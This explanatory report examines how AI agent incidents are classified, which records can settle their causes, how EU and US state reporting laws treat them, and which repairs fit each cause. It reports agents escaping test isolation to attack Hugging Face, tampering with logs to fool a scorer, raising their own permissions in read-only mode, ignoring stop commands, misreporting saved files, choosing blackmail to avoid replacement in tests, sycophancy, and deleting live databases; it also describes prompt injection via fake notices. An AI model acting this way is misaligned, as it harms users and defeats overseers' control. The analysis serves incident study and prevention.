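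This design separates attacks from other failures well. The registry has 92 "safety failures", in which no adversary supplied a trigger. Of these, 87 did real harm, making up nearly half of the 184 harmful events. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents, and found that every test involved an attacker, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a database unprompted.

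But the registry doesn't separate capability failures from value failures among the 92. Its closest code, "Rogue Agents", is borrowed from a security organisation's list and covers agents that behave "harmfully or deceptively" outside their intended function. It also includes agents run by attackers. The registry lacks other information that would help with diagnosis, such as the agent's access to tools, which is listed as "unknown" in all 487 records. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how they collect and classify incidents.

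Wang and colleagues studied 695 incidents from two public databases and sorted them into 12 kinds of breakdown between people and agents. They based each category on evidence visible in the reports, "rather than inferred intentions or mental states". Two of the researchers separately coded a fifth of the incidents, and their agreement ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across categories.

Two incidents show how this differs from the observatory's approach.

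| Incident | Shaffer Shane and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| An agent continued deleting emails after its user told it to stop | Misalignment: it explicitly ignored the commands | Failed intervention: the commands did not halt it |
| A volunteer rejected an agent's code for the software library matplotlib, and it published a post attacking him | Strategic misalignment, and the only score of 8 | Boundary violation: it acted on someone outside its task |

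The descriptions in the right-hand column remain true whatever the cause turns out to be, and they show what to repair. If a stop command fails, the user needs a better stop control, whether the agent defied the command or never received it.

The drawback is that incidents with very different causes share a label. "Boundary violation", the most common category with 261 incidents, covers the attack on the volunteer, a shopping agent that bought eggs when a journalist had only asked where to find cheap ones, and an image tool that lightened an Asian student's skin when she wanted a more professional photograph. The attack looks most like the pursuit of an unwanted goal, while the skin lightening looks like bias learned from data. The total is therefore little help in judging whether agents are becoming more deceptive.

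### The records that could settle a case

Ezell and colleagues say an investigator who wants to go further would need timestamped logs of the system prompt, the user's messages, any outside material the model read, its written reasoning, and its actions. The investigator would also need the exact model version and settings to rerun the incident, and a history of recent changes to the system. For each tool, the records should show what permissions the agent had, how it got them, what it tried to do, and the tool's state before and after.

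They also divide an agent's work into four steps, any of which can fail. The steps describe behaviour and don't assume a humanlike mind. The next table gives one interpretation of the inbox deletion using these steps, assuming the logs show that the stop commands reached the model.

| Step that failed | What the agent did | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Overlooked the commands | Its inputs and reasoning at that moment |
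| Understanding | Read them but didn't apply them to the deletions | Reruns with clearer wording |
| Decision | Understood them and continued | Reasoning, and reruns with a different goal |
| Execution | Tried to stop but had already started a bulk deletion | Tool records with exact times |

Only a failure at the decision step would suggest a value failure, and even that could reflect poor judgement about what the user wanted.

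Written reasoning is the easiest of these records to trust too much. Ezell and colleagues note that it doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. They also cite research in which penalising models for reasoning about reward hacking led some to hide the behaviour. A trace with no sign of bad intent is therefore weak evidence that there was none. Tool records don't depend on the model's account of itself, so they are a better check on claims such as "I saved the file".

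Much of this material is private, so Ezell and colleagues propose two levels of access. An incident report would include redacted logs, the model version and a list of tools, and the developer would keep complete logs for investigators who ask. But an investigator who hears about an incident two months later may have only a screenshot, because developers don't always keep logs that long. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers opt out of storage.

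### Confusion that looks like scheming, and scheming that looks like confusion

A register designed to find scheming will label some confusion as scheming, while one designed to find errors will miss some deception. The bookmark script supports the first half of this objection. The second half is harder to test, because a missed deception leaves no entry. But MIT's classifier hardly ever used its category for AI pursuing its own goals, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of their cases. Part of that gap comes from the database's reliance on news stories rather than from its categories.

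The observatory can make both mistakes at once. It treats doubtful cases as errors, so it will exclude an agent that disguises sabotage as a blunder, as a competent schemer would. It also relies on users noticing that something is wrong and posting about it on X, so it misses deceptions that work.

Two of its cases show how much the evidence behind similar labels can vary. Claude Opus 4.6 told a user that it had saved some files, and confirmed this twice when asked, but the material existed only in the conversation and was later lost. The paper lists this as strategic deception, but a model that had lost track of what it had written to disk would have given the same answers. In the other case, OpenAI's Codex was running in read-only mode. It noted the restriction in its reasoning, then raised its own permissions and wrote a file anyway. Ignorance of the restriction is a poor explanation for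 this, although the agent may have misjudged whether the user would mind.

Confessions are less useful as evidence of intent than they seem. Several agents in the collection "admitted" their motives when users confronted them, including one that said it had faked a repair "so you'd stop being angry". A model that has learned to please people might agree with an accusation just as the refund chatbot agrees to refunds. An investigator could test for this by accusing the model of something the logs show it didn't do and seeing whether it confesses to that too.

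Kumar and colleagues' method for handling disputed labels would suit the other registers. They marked 113 records in which it was debatable whether the agent itself had acted. They then recalculated the share of agent-caused events that did real harm, once assuming the agent had acted in all of these records and once assuming it had acted in none. The share ranged from 27% to 42%, around their main figure of 33%. The observatory could likewise report a lower figure of 30 incidents that were clearly not ordinary errors and an upper figure of 698 that probably weren't. The lower figure would be strict, because a score of 7 also requires the behaviour to be strategic or notably covert.

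Logs for even a small random sample would narrow that range. Suppose developers released logs for 50 of the 516 incidents that scored 5, and 20 of those incidents were ordinary errors. The true share of errors would probably lie between 26% and 54%, or roughly 140 to 280 incidents.

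## What reporting laws ask about the cause

OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, but the European Union and several American states now require developers to report certain incidents. Those reports could contain facts that news stories and social media posts lack. How useful they are for diagnosing failures depends on which events developers must report and whether they must state a cause.

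### A European definition based on harm

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort emergency patients or screen job applicants, to report any "serious incident". The definition, quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, covers any incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

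The definition doesn't mention causes. Suppose a hospital's system gives a man with a heart attack a low priority, and he dies in the waiting room. The system may not have recognised his symptoms, an intruder may have tampered with the records it reads, or it may have learned to rank patients by what their treatment would cost. In each case the death is a serious incident, and the provider has 10 days to report it. The limit is 2 days for critical infrastructure and 15 for most other harms. The word "indirectly" means the definition also covers operator failures, such as a nurse accepting a ranking she should have questioned. But if she notices the mistake and moves the man to the front, the provider has nothing to report, because the definition covers only harm that has happened.

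The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template for high-risk systems in September 2025. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, providers first answer "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and leave the definitive root cause for a final report. This order is sensible, since few providers will know the cause within 10 days. But a provider could answer both questions with "the model gave an incorrect output". The paper warns that open-ended questions with little guidance may produce uninformative reports unless a formal investigation follows.

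### Rules on accuracy and security, but not on objectives

The Act does separate some causes in the rules that apply before anything goes wrong. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Cybersecurity means resisting people who try to change what the system does, including by data poisoning and adversarial examples, which the article lists. The accuracy and robustness requirements are mainly aimed at capability failures, and the cybersecurity requirement at adversarial ones.

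Article 15 has no matching requirement that a system pursue the objective its provider intended. The hospital's provider might have trained its system to predict the cost of treatment as a stand-in for medical need. The system could predict cost accurately, handle unusual patients and withstand attacks, yet rank poorer patients too low because hospitals had spent less on them. The articles on risk management, training data and human oversight might still lead someone to find the fault, but that person would probably treat it as a risk or a bias, and nobody would have to record that the objective was wrong. The closest rule in Article 15 covers feedback loops, in which a system that keeps learning takes in its own biased outputs.

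### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. They can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply, and the code covers causes in more detail. Ezell and colleagues noted that its third draft called for the "chain of events" and a "root cause analysis", but that the EU hadn't described how to do such an analysis or what information to use.

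The final code, from July 2025, is more specific. It requires the analysis to describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. A reader could recognise a prompt injection from such a report but could more easily miss a wrong objective, because the factors named in the code concern the conversation and the safeguards more than the training.

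Ezell and colleagues propose a framework that would partly fill this gap. It has separate headings for system factors (such as training data and rewards), contextual factors (such as the task, the tools and hostile text) and cognitive errors (such as misreading a request). A misspecified reward could go under either of the first two, since a developer might redesign the reward or explain the task better. They advise choosing the heading that best helps to find a correction.

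The code also requires signatories to always assess four risks, including loss of control, and lists misalignment as a possible source of that risk. So the European rules cover value failures, but mainly as something to look for in advance. If a model resists correction in a test, the provider may revise its risk assessment without filing an incident report. The code sets a five-day reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including those in which a model copies out its own weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine its behaviour).

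### The Commission's inquiries and the research exemption

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2026, and one of its early cases may involve agents that got out of their tests. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

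Some lawyers argue that such testing falls outside the Act, which exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Their argument fits the unreleased research model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It looks weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did their damage on another company's servers.

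Even without the exemption, the break-in might not count as a serious incident. It killed nobody and isn't known to have disrupted critical infrastructure, so the Commission would have to show serious harm to property or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights.

### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of "frontier" models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A shop that only uses such a model to run its refund chatbot has no duty to report. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI legislation, lists the four kinds of "critical safety incident". The middle column of the table is an interpretation.

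| Critical safety incident | Closest kind of failure | Must anyone have come to harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft | Adversarial failure | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Misuse or value failure | Yes, apparently on a very large scale |
| Loss of control of a model | Value failure, though error or poor supervision could contribute | Yes, death or bodily injury |
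| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Value failure | No |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

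That last condition may exclude even deadly capability failures. Suppose a frontier model runs a hospital pharmacy unsupervised, miscalculates a dose and kills 60 people. A pharmacist who made the same honest mistake would not normally be guilty of murder or assault, so the deaths probably wouldn't fall under catastrophic risk. They would still be reportable if they counted as a loss of control, but SB 53 doesn't define that term. An error that does less harm is even less likely to be reportable.

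Deception is the only kind of incident that a developer may have to report before anyone is hurt. It qualifies only if the model used deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. An agent's false claim to a user that it has saved some files doesn't qualify, because the user isn't the developer and the claim doesn't subvert any controls or monitoring.

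Like a disclosure rule limited to misalignment, this clause requires a company to diagnose the cause of an incident before it can tell whether the clause applies. If an agent's log omits a forbidden action, the agent may have hidden the action or the logging software may have dropped a line. Only hiding the action would be deception, and the company that has to decide which happened has an interest in the answer.

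### What goes into the report

In AGORA's copy of the law, the state's form for reporting a qualifying event must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The list does not include the cause. The reasons will sometimes reveal it anyway, since a developer reporting deception has to explain why it thinks the model was deceptive. But a developer reporting a death after a loss of control could describe the injury and the model's actions without saying whether the model misunderstood an order or defied it.

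The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If it learns more later, it may amend the report but doesn't have to. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary, but the information will be anonymised and combined, so it will be of little help in correcting individual labels in incident databases.

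Large developers must also send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The authorities could learn from this that a model tends to evade oversight before it causes an incident. But the summary describes what a company thinks its models might do and is not a record of what a model did on a particular day.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. The guide says California will need to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Given that purpose, the missing question about cause is a flaw. Legislators could see from a count of loss-of-control deaths that something was wrong, but not whether to require better training, stronger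 security or closer supervision.

### Why the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable

The break-in happened within seven months of SB 53 taking effect. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the event didn't meet the reporting threshold. This seems to follow from the law's definitions, since the agents carried out a cyberattack, apparently without meaningful human oversight, but nobody was injured and there is no sign of damage close to $1 billion.

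The remaining category is deception, since the agents had tampered with records of their own actions to fool a scorer. ExploitGym was an evaluation, but it was meant to bring out hacking skill, not deception, so the exception for evaluations may not have applied. It is less clear that fooling a test's scorer subverts a developer's "controls or monitoring", or that it materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI said it saw no effect on its monitors' logs, which supports the state's view, but others could reasonably have disagreed.

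Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to extend the law, which the company had once opposed, to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. That extension alone would not have made the break-in reportable, because SB 53 already covers internal use and the break-in did not meet the law's harm requirement.

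An advantage of OpenAI's wording is that nobody would need to settle what the agents were trying to do. But it protects only third parties, so it would not cover the later intrusion by agents into OpenAI's own systems. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the state has since sued OpenAI over the break-in, but a lawsuit is separate from a duty to report.

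### New York, Illinois and the OECD

The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have treated the break-in differently. The law firm Hunton's summary, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, lists events that would have counted even if they caused no harm, provided they gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. These included the escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of technical controls, and a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The agents had got through their isolation and attacked a company that no user had asked them to attack. OpenAI would still have had to judge whether the break-in raised the risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. It would not have had to judge whether the agents had been deceptive.

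New York dropped that list. The final version of its law, which the governor signed in March 2026, uses California's definition of a critical safety incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that Illinois's SB 315 closely follows the definitions in both states. All three laws therefore have the same gap for deadly but honest errors.

The deadlines differ more. The New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) gives developers 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to form a reasonable belief that it has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version of SB 315 that the Illinois Senate passed, also gives them 72 hours from a reasonable belief. This difference matters most for deception. A Californian developer that is still investigating could argue that it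 hasn't yet "discovered" a critical safety incident, whereas a developer can form a reasonable belief well before its investigation ends.

The common reporting framework of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, is a voluntary benchmark with 29 criteria. It defines an incident by actual harm, much as the EU does, but includes far more questions about causes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* explains that a reporter can say whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, choose categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error, and describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system. The framework also covers how autonomous the system was and whether several systems interacted. These questions would separate an attack or an operator failure from other causes fairly well. A reporter who knew that the model had a wrong objective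 could include this in the description of the model's failure.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Time to report | Does it ask for a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Applies in stages | 2, 10 or 15 days | Yes, a likely cause and later a root cause |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, supporting duties already in force | 2 to 15 days | Yes, a root-cause analysis |
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days | No |
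| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours in the Senate's text | No |
| OECD framework | Voluntary | None | Yes, in detail |

### Three cases under the same rules

The table compares how the laws treat three events. In the first, the hospital's system fails to recognise a heart attack and the patient dies. In the second, a stranger's email contains a prompt injection that makes an office assistant send out customers' personal files. In the third, an agent edits its developer's logs to hide that it has given itself wider access, and nobody is hurt. The table assumes that each model is large enough for the state laws and that the EU rules cover each system. The classifications are an interpretation.

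| Case | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois | OECD definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal medical error | Reportable | Not reportable, unless it counts as loss of control | Incident |
| Prompt injection that leaks personal data | Reportable if it breaches duties that protect fundamental rights | Not reportable | Incident on the same condition |
| Deception without injury | Not reportable | Reportable if it materially raises catastrophic risk | Hazard |

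None of these laws requires a report in all three cases. The European rules cover the death and probably the leak, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, but not the deception. The state laws can cover the deception but not the leak, because the attacker deceived the model rather than the model deceiving its developer. The OECD's term "hazard", which Ezell and colleagues quote, covers events that could plausibly lead to an incident, so the edited logs would at least count as a hazard.

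Other laws fill some of the gaps. European data protection law sets a 72-hour deadline for notifying the authorities of many leaks. If the hospital's system is legally a medical device, the AI Act leaves reports of deaths to medical device law. The Act's high-risk rules for such devices were not due to apply before August 2027 anyway.

A small change to the medical case shows how much the state laws depend on diagnosing the cause of a failure. Suppose staff had told the system to stop ranking patients, and it carried on until the man died. This looks like a loss of control, but a developer might call it a software fault if the order never reached the model, as could have happened when the OpenClaw agent went on deleting emails. In Europe the death is a serious incident whichever explanation is right.

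### Whether a report should wait for harm

The main argument for triggers based on harm is that a death or a power cut is usually easier to establish than a motive, and a company can't avoid reporting it by attributing it to a bug. Waiting for a diagnosis could also take too long. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July. If the break-in had been reportable from that day, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July and California's 15-day deadline on 4 August. OpenAI's and METR's detailed findings came out on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI made the link.

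When an AI system harms people, they can also complain. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If an agent quietly edits its developer's logs, there may be no victim to notice, so discovery depends heavily on the developer's own monitoring.

The objection is that a rule based only on harm hides value failures until somebody gets hurt. Suppose that one act of deception in 500 eventually injures someone, and that the acts are independent. The chance that 300 such acts injure nobody is

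(499/500)³⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

so a regulator would be more likely than not to have heard nothing after 300 warnings. Ordinary errors can stay hidden in the same way, but customers often notice them and developers test for them. A model that deceives its overseers may be concealing the evidence that would have led someone to correct it. At OpenAI, staff knew about the agents' message board in May and June, when a rule based on harm would have given them nothing to report.

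Requiring reports of every near miss would also have drawbacks. Regulators could receive thousands of reports about confused agents and misread instructions, much like the doubtful posts in the Loss of Control Observatory, and might overlook the few that matter. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that a wider reporting duty may burden companies and authorities, especially if people have to review each report. It also cites researchers at Georgetown who favour mandatory reports of near misses, and the view that small harms can add up to severe ones.

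Triggers based on conduct would avoid much of this difficulty, as they would in companies' voluntary disclosures. A law could require a report whenever an agent leaves its test environment, alters a log or uses a credential it wasn't given, if the act is above a set level of seriousness. It could still require reports of actual harm, and let developers report the cause later. The Commission's template already follows that order. The three state laws allow a developer to amend its report when it finds the cause, and would need only a small change to require it.

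## How the diagnosis changes the repair

A shop that knows why its chatbot promised a refund on a discounted coat can match the repair to the cause. If the chatbot lacked the current policy, the shop can add it to the chatbot's instructions, test the chatbot on a few hundred questions and let it handle only the topics it gets right. If a customer got the promise by using a fake notice from head office, the shop should keep customers' text separate from its own instructions as far as the technology allows, limit what the chatbot can do on its own and watch for further attempts. If training taught the chatbot to please customers, the shop has to change what training rewards. It should then audit far more than refunds, because the same habit could affect answers about delivery dates or product advice.

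The table sets out what each repair would probably do in each case. The entries are reasoned from the causes, not measured.

| Repair | It did not know the policy | A customer pasted in a fake notice | It learned to please customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the current policy | Stops most false promises | Little effect, since it already had the policy | Little effect, for the same reason |
| Mark customers' text as data, not instructions | No effect | Makes the attack harder, but not impossible | No effect |
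| Reward correct answers instead of high ratings | It may admit ignorance more often, but still lacks the policy | Helps if eagerness to agree made the notice work | Removes the source of the habit |
| Make staff approve every refund | Stops the payment, not the promise | Stops the payment, not the promise | Stops the payment, not the promise |

A repair for the wrong cause can look successful. Suppose a shop's chatbot falsely promises refunds on discounted coats because it learned to please customers, and the shop tries to fix this by giving it the refund policy. A tester then asks whether discounted coats are refundable. The chatbot correctly says no, because the tester has nothing to gain from a refund. It would have passed this test before the repair too, and it will still make the false promise to the next disappointed customer.

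Value failures also need different repairs depending on how the model learned its objective. If a chatbot learned the wrong objective from satisfaction ratings, it helps to reward correct answers instead. That change does nothing if the chatbot was already rewarded for correct answers but was trained only with customers who were entitled to refunds. In that case, it needs training with customers who aren't entitled to them.

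Hoffmann recommends different remedies for the mechanisms of harm in the Georgetown study. Testing can reduce AI failures, but some will happen anyway, so deployers should offer a complaints procedure in which a person reviews the decision. For attacks, a patch may not exist or may cost too much, and a defence against one attack often fails against similar ones. Hoffmann therefore advises developers to assume that parts of a system will be compromised and to avoid basing an important output on a single input. The shop could follow this advice by checking any "notice from head office" against its own policy database. The remedy for harm from a working system used in the wrong setting is an impact assessment before deployment, including consultation with the people the system will affect.

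These remedies don't substitute for one another. Security measures don't fix a badly chosen setting, and performance tests don't make human supervisors more alert. The scheme doesn't treat a wrong objective as a separate mechanism, so it offers no separate remedy for one. A manager who classified the chatbot that learned to please as an "AI failure" would find advice about accuracy and reliability, but none about the ratings.

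### What it costs to block misuse

The repair for misuse is to make the model refuse, but this can also hinder legitimate use, which Hoffmann calls the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". A model usually can't tell what a user intends, so a safeguard that stops it writing phishing emails will probably also stop it writing some honest ones. Safeguards against malicious code can also make the ordinary programs it writes worse.

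Say 1,000 customers ask the shop's chatbot for a replacement receipt, and 10 of them are planning fraud. A filter that refuses 90% of the fraudsters and 5% of everyone else would stop 9 frauds and turn away about 50 honest customers. That may be worth it if the frauds are expensive, but if the shop's losses came from fake notices, the filter would turn away honest customers without reducing those losses.

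### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had to repair a value failure in public after it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The model began to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive acts. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this to too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check.

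OpenAI's tests before launch did not catch this. Results looked good in its standard behaviour evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users, but such trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped cause the problem. A shop would make the same mistake if it audited its refund chatbot by asking whether customers were satisfied. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. It also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a release.

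The company weighed the testers' doubts against the good numbers and decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April it could see the problem. That night it changed the system prompt as a stopgap, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Restoring the old model required almost no diagnosis, because OpenAI only needed an earlier version without the fault. Preventing a repeat required much more. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, and give more weight to hands-on testing even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to revise its use of feedback to favour long-term satisfaction. That is a better measure than an immediate thumbs-up, but it can still reward sycophancy, because people can stay satisfied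 for years with an adviser who never disagrees with them.

### Training on the test, or on the reasons

Anthropic tried several repairs for a different value failure on the same model, so their results can be compared more closely. In earlier tests, its Claude models had sometimes chosen blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas, for example to avoid being replaced. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) retrained Claude Sonnet 4 on various sets of examples and measured how often it made such choices in three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

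The researchers first tried the obvious repair: they generated thousands of dilemmas resembling the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well, and trained the model on those. In another version, they prompted the AI to reason about its ethics when writing the examples, then removed the prompt before training. In a third set of examples, a user faced the dilemma instead of the AI, and the AI gave advice.

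| Training examples | Amount of text | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also explains its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

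Training on advice matched the best result from training on test-like dilemmas, with about a 28th of the text. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score in separate automated audits, where training on test-like dilemmas didn't reduce misbehaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the final step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the rate of harmful choices was 19%.

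Training on test-like cases also stops the test from being a useful warning, because it lowers the test score while the tendency may survive in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues still think direct training is sensible for a narrow fault, such as susceptibility to one particular jailbreak.

The choice of repair also depended on why the model misbehaved. Anthropic considered whether its safety training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, whether the behaviour had spread from some other part of training, or whether safety training had left a gap. It now favours the last explanation. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 had consisted of ordinary chats without tools, so in an unfamiliar role the model may have fallen back on what it had read about AIs, including science fiction. Two findings fit this account. The model misbehaved more when the AI in one scenario had a name other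 than Claude, and training on a large set of documents about Claude's values, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

A repair that works is only partial evidence about the cause, since aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. But Kutasov and colleagues also found that alignment kept improving during later reinforcement learning, which would be surprising if the rewards were teaching the model to blackmail people. If the rewards had been at fault, better examples might not have been enough. The researchers say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack in training that encourages it. If the refund chatbot were trained on ethics, each new batch of customer ratings would work against that training.

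### Repairing many faults at once

Perhaps developers could skip the diagnosis and train against every known fault together. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, provide the best evidence for this. They had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods for ten faults, including hallucination, prompt injection, jailbreaks, sycophancy and reward hacking. In the main experiments, the agents worked on one fault at a time in small models. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

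improvement = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

They then combined three to five tests of the same fault using a geometric mean, which multiplies the results and takes a root. If a method scores 0.8 on two tests and 0 on a third, its ordinary average is about 0.53, but its geometric mean is 0. An agent therefore couldn't score well by fixing only the easy version of a fault.

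For every fault, the best-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. When agents trained against only one test, the improvement didn't carry over, much as in Anthropic's experiments. In a separate week-long run on two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, the agents reduced all ten faults together.

This challenges the idea that every cause needs its own repair. A developer with good tests for a fake notice, a missing policy and an eagerness to please could improve the refund chatbot on all three without deciding which one caused last week's promise. But a developer can only test for a fault that someone has identified, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update. This kind of training also can't supply a policy that the shop changed an hour ago.

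### Limits that help whatever the cause

The strongest argument against spending much effort on diagnosis is that ordinary engineering can prevent harm whatever the cause. If an agent can't delete a database, it makes little difference whether it would have done so because it was confused, because it was defiant or because someone tricked it.

Replit, whose AI agent builds software for users, took this approach in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an app when the agent deleted his live database. SaaStr put the loss at 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. According to Fortune (2025), this happened during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent changes to live systems. The agent afterwards said it had panicked at empty query results and broken explicit instructions. It also told Lemkin he couldn't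 restore the data, but he did. He thought the agent had either made this up or not known about the recovery options.

The deletion could therefore have been a value failure, a capability failure or, since the agent had access to live data while the app was still in development, an operator failure. Without waiting to find out which, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company was automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its recovery tools and building a mode in which the agent could only plan. On 1 August, Replit also gave the agent access to the company's documentation (Replit, 2025), which might prevent wrong answers about recovery if ignorance had caused them.

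Separating the development database from the live one is the most important of these changes. Replit now tells users that its agent cannot modify the live database and can only read a copy of it. When a user publishes an app, changes to the structure of the development database can still reach the live one, but Replit flags those that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

Amazon chose a similar repair even though people disagreed about the cause. In December 2025, its cloud service for tracking costs went down in one region. According to the Financial Times, as relayed by GeekWire, engineers had let Amazon's Kiro coding agent make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and denied that AI was the cause. It then introduced safeguards, including mandatory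 peer review for access to live systems. These safeguards make sense on either account, so settling the dispute would probably not have changed them.

A company should usually set limits like these before it finishes its investigation, because they take little time and money and protect against failures whose causes nobody has thought of.

### What the limits leave unrepaired

A limit protects only the systems where it is installed. In April 2026, nine months after Replit's repairs, another company's coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which handles reservations for car rental firms. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, quoted in an AI Incident Database report, the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, also deleted the backups, and it took nine seconds. The hosting company, Railway, later helped repair the damage.

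This case can be used to argue for fixing either the surrounding systems or the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Railway let a single command wipe the data without confirmation, kept the backups on the same volume, and issued access tokens with broad permissions. Better limits would have prevented the loss. But Replit's limits couldn't protect a customer of Railway, and whatever leads agents to delete data will still be present when they are used at another company with inadequate limits. The two deletions may have had different causes, so their resemblance alone doesn't establish a common tendency.

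A harmless episode shows more clearly how a learned habit can outlast a product change. OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced this to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had favoured answers containing such creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblins. The number of goblins per response was therefore

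(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

times as high as in other responses. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, and the goblins declined. They increased again in GPT-5.5, which never had that personality, because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. Examples written by earlier models had also carried the habit into its training data. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data for future training, but for GPT-5.5 it had to add an instruction to the prompt.

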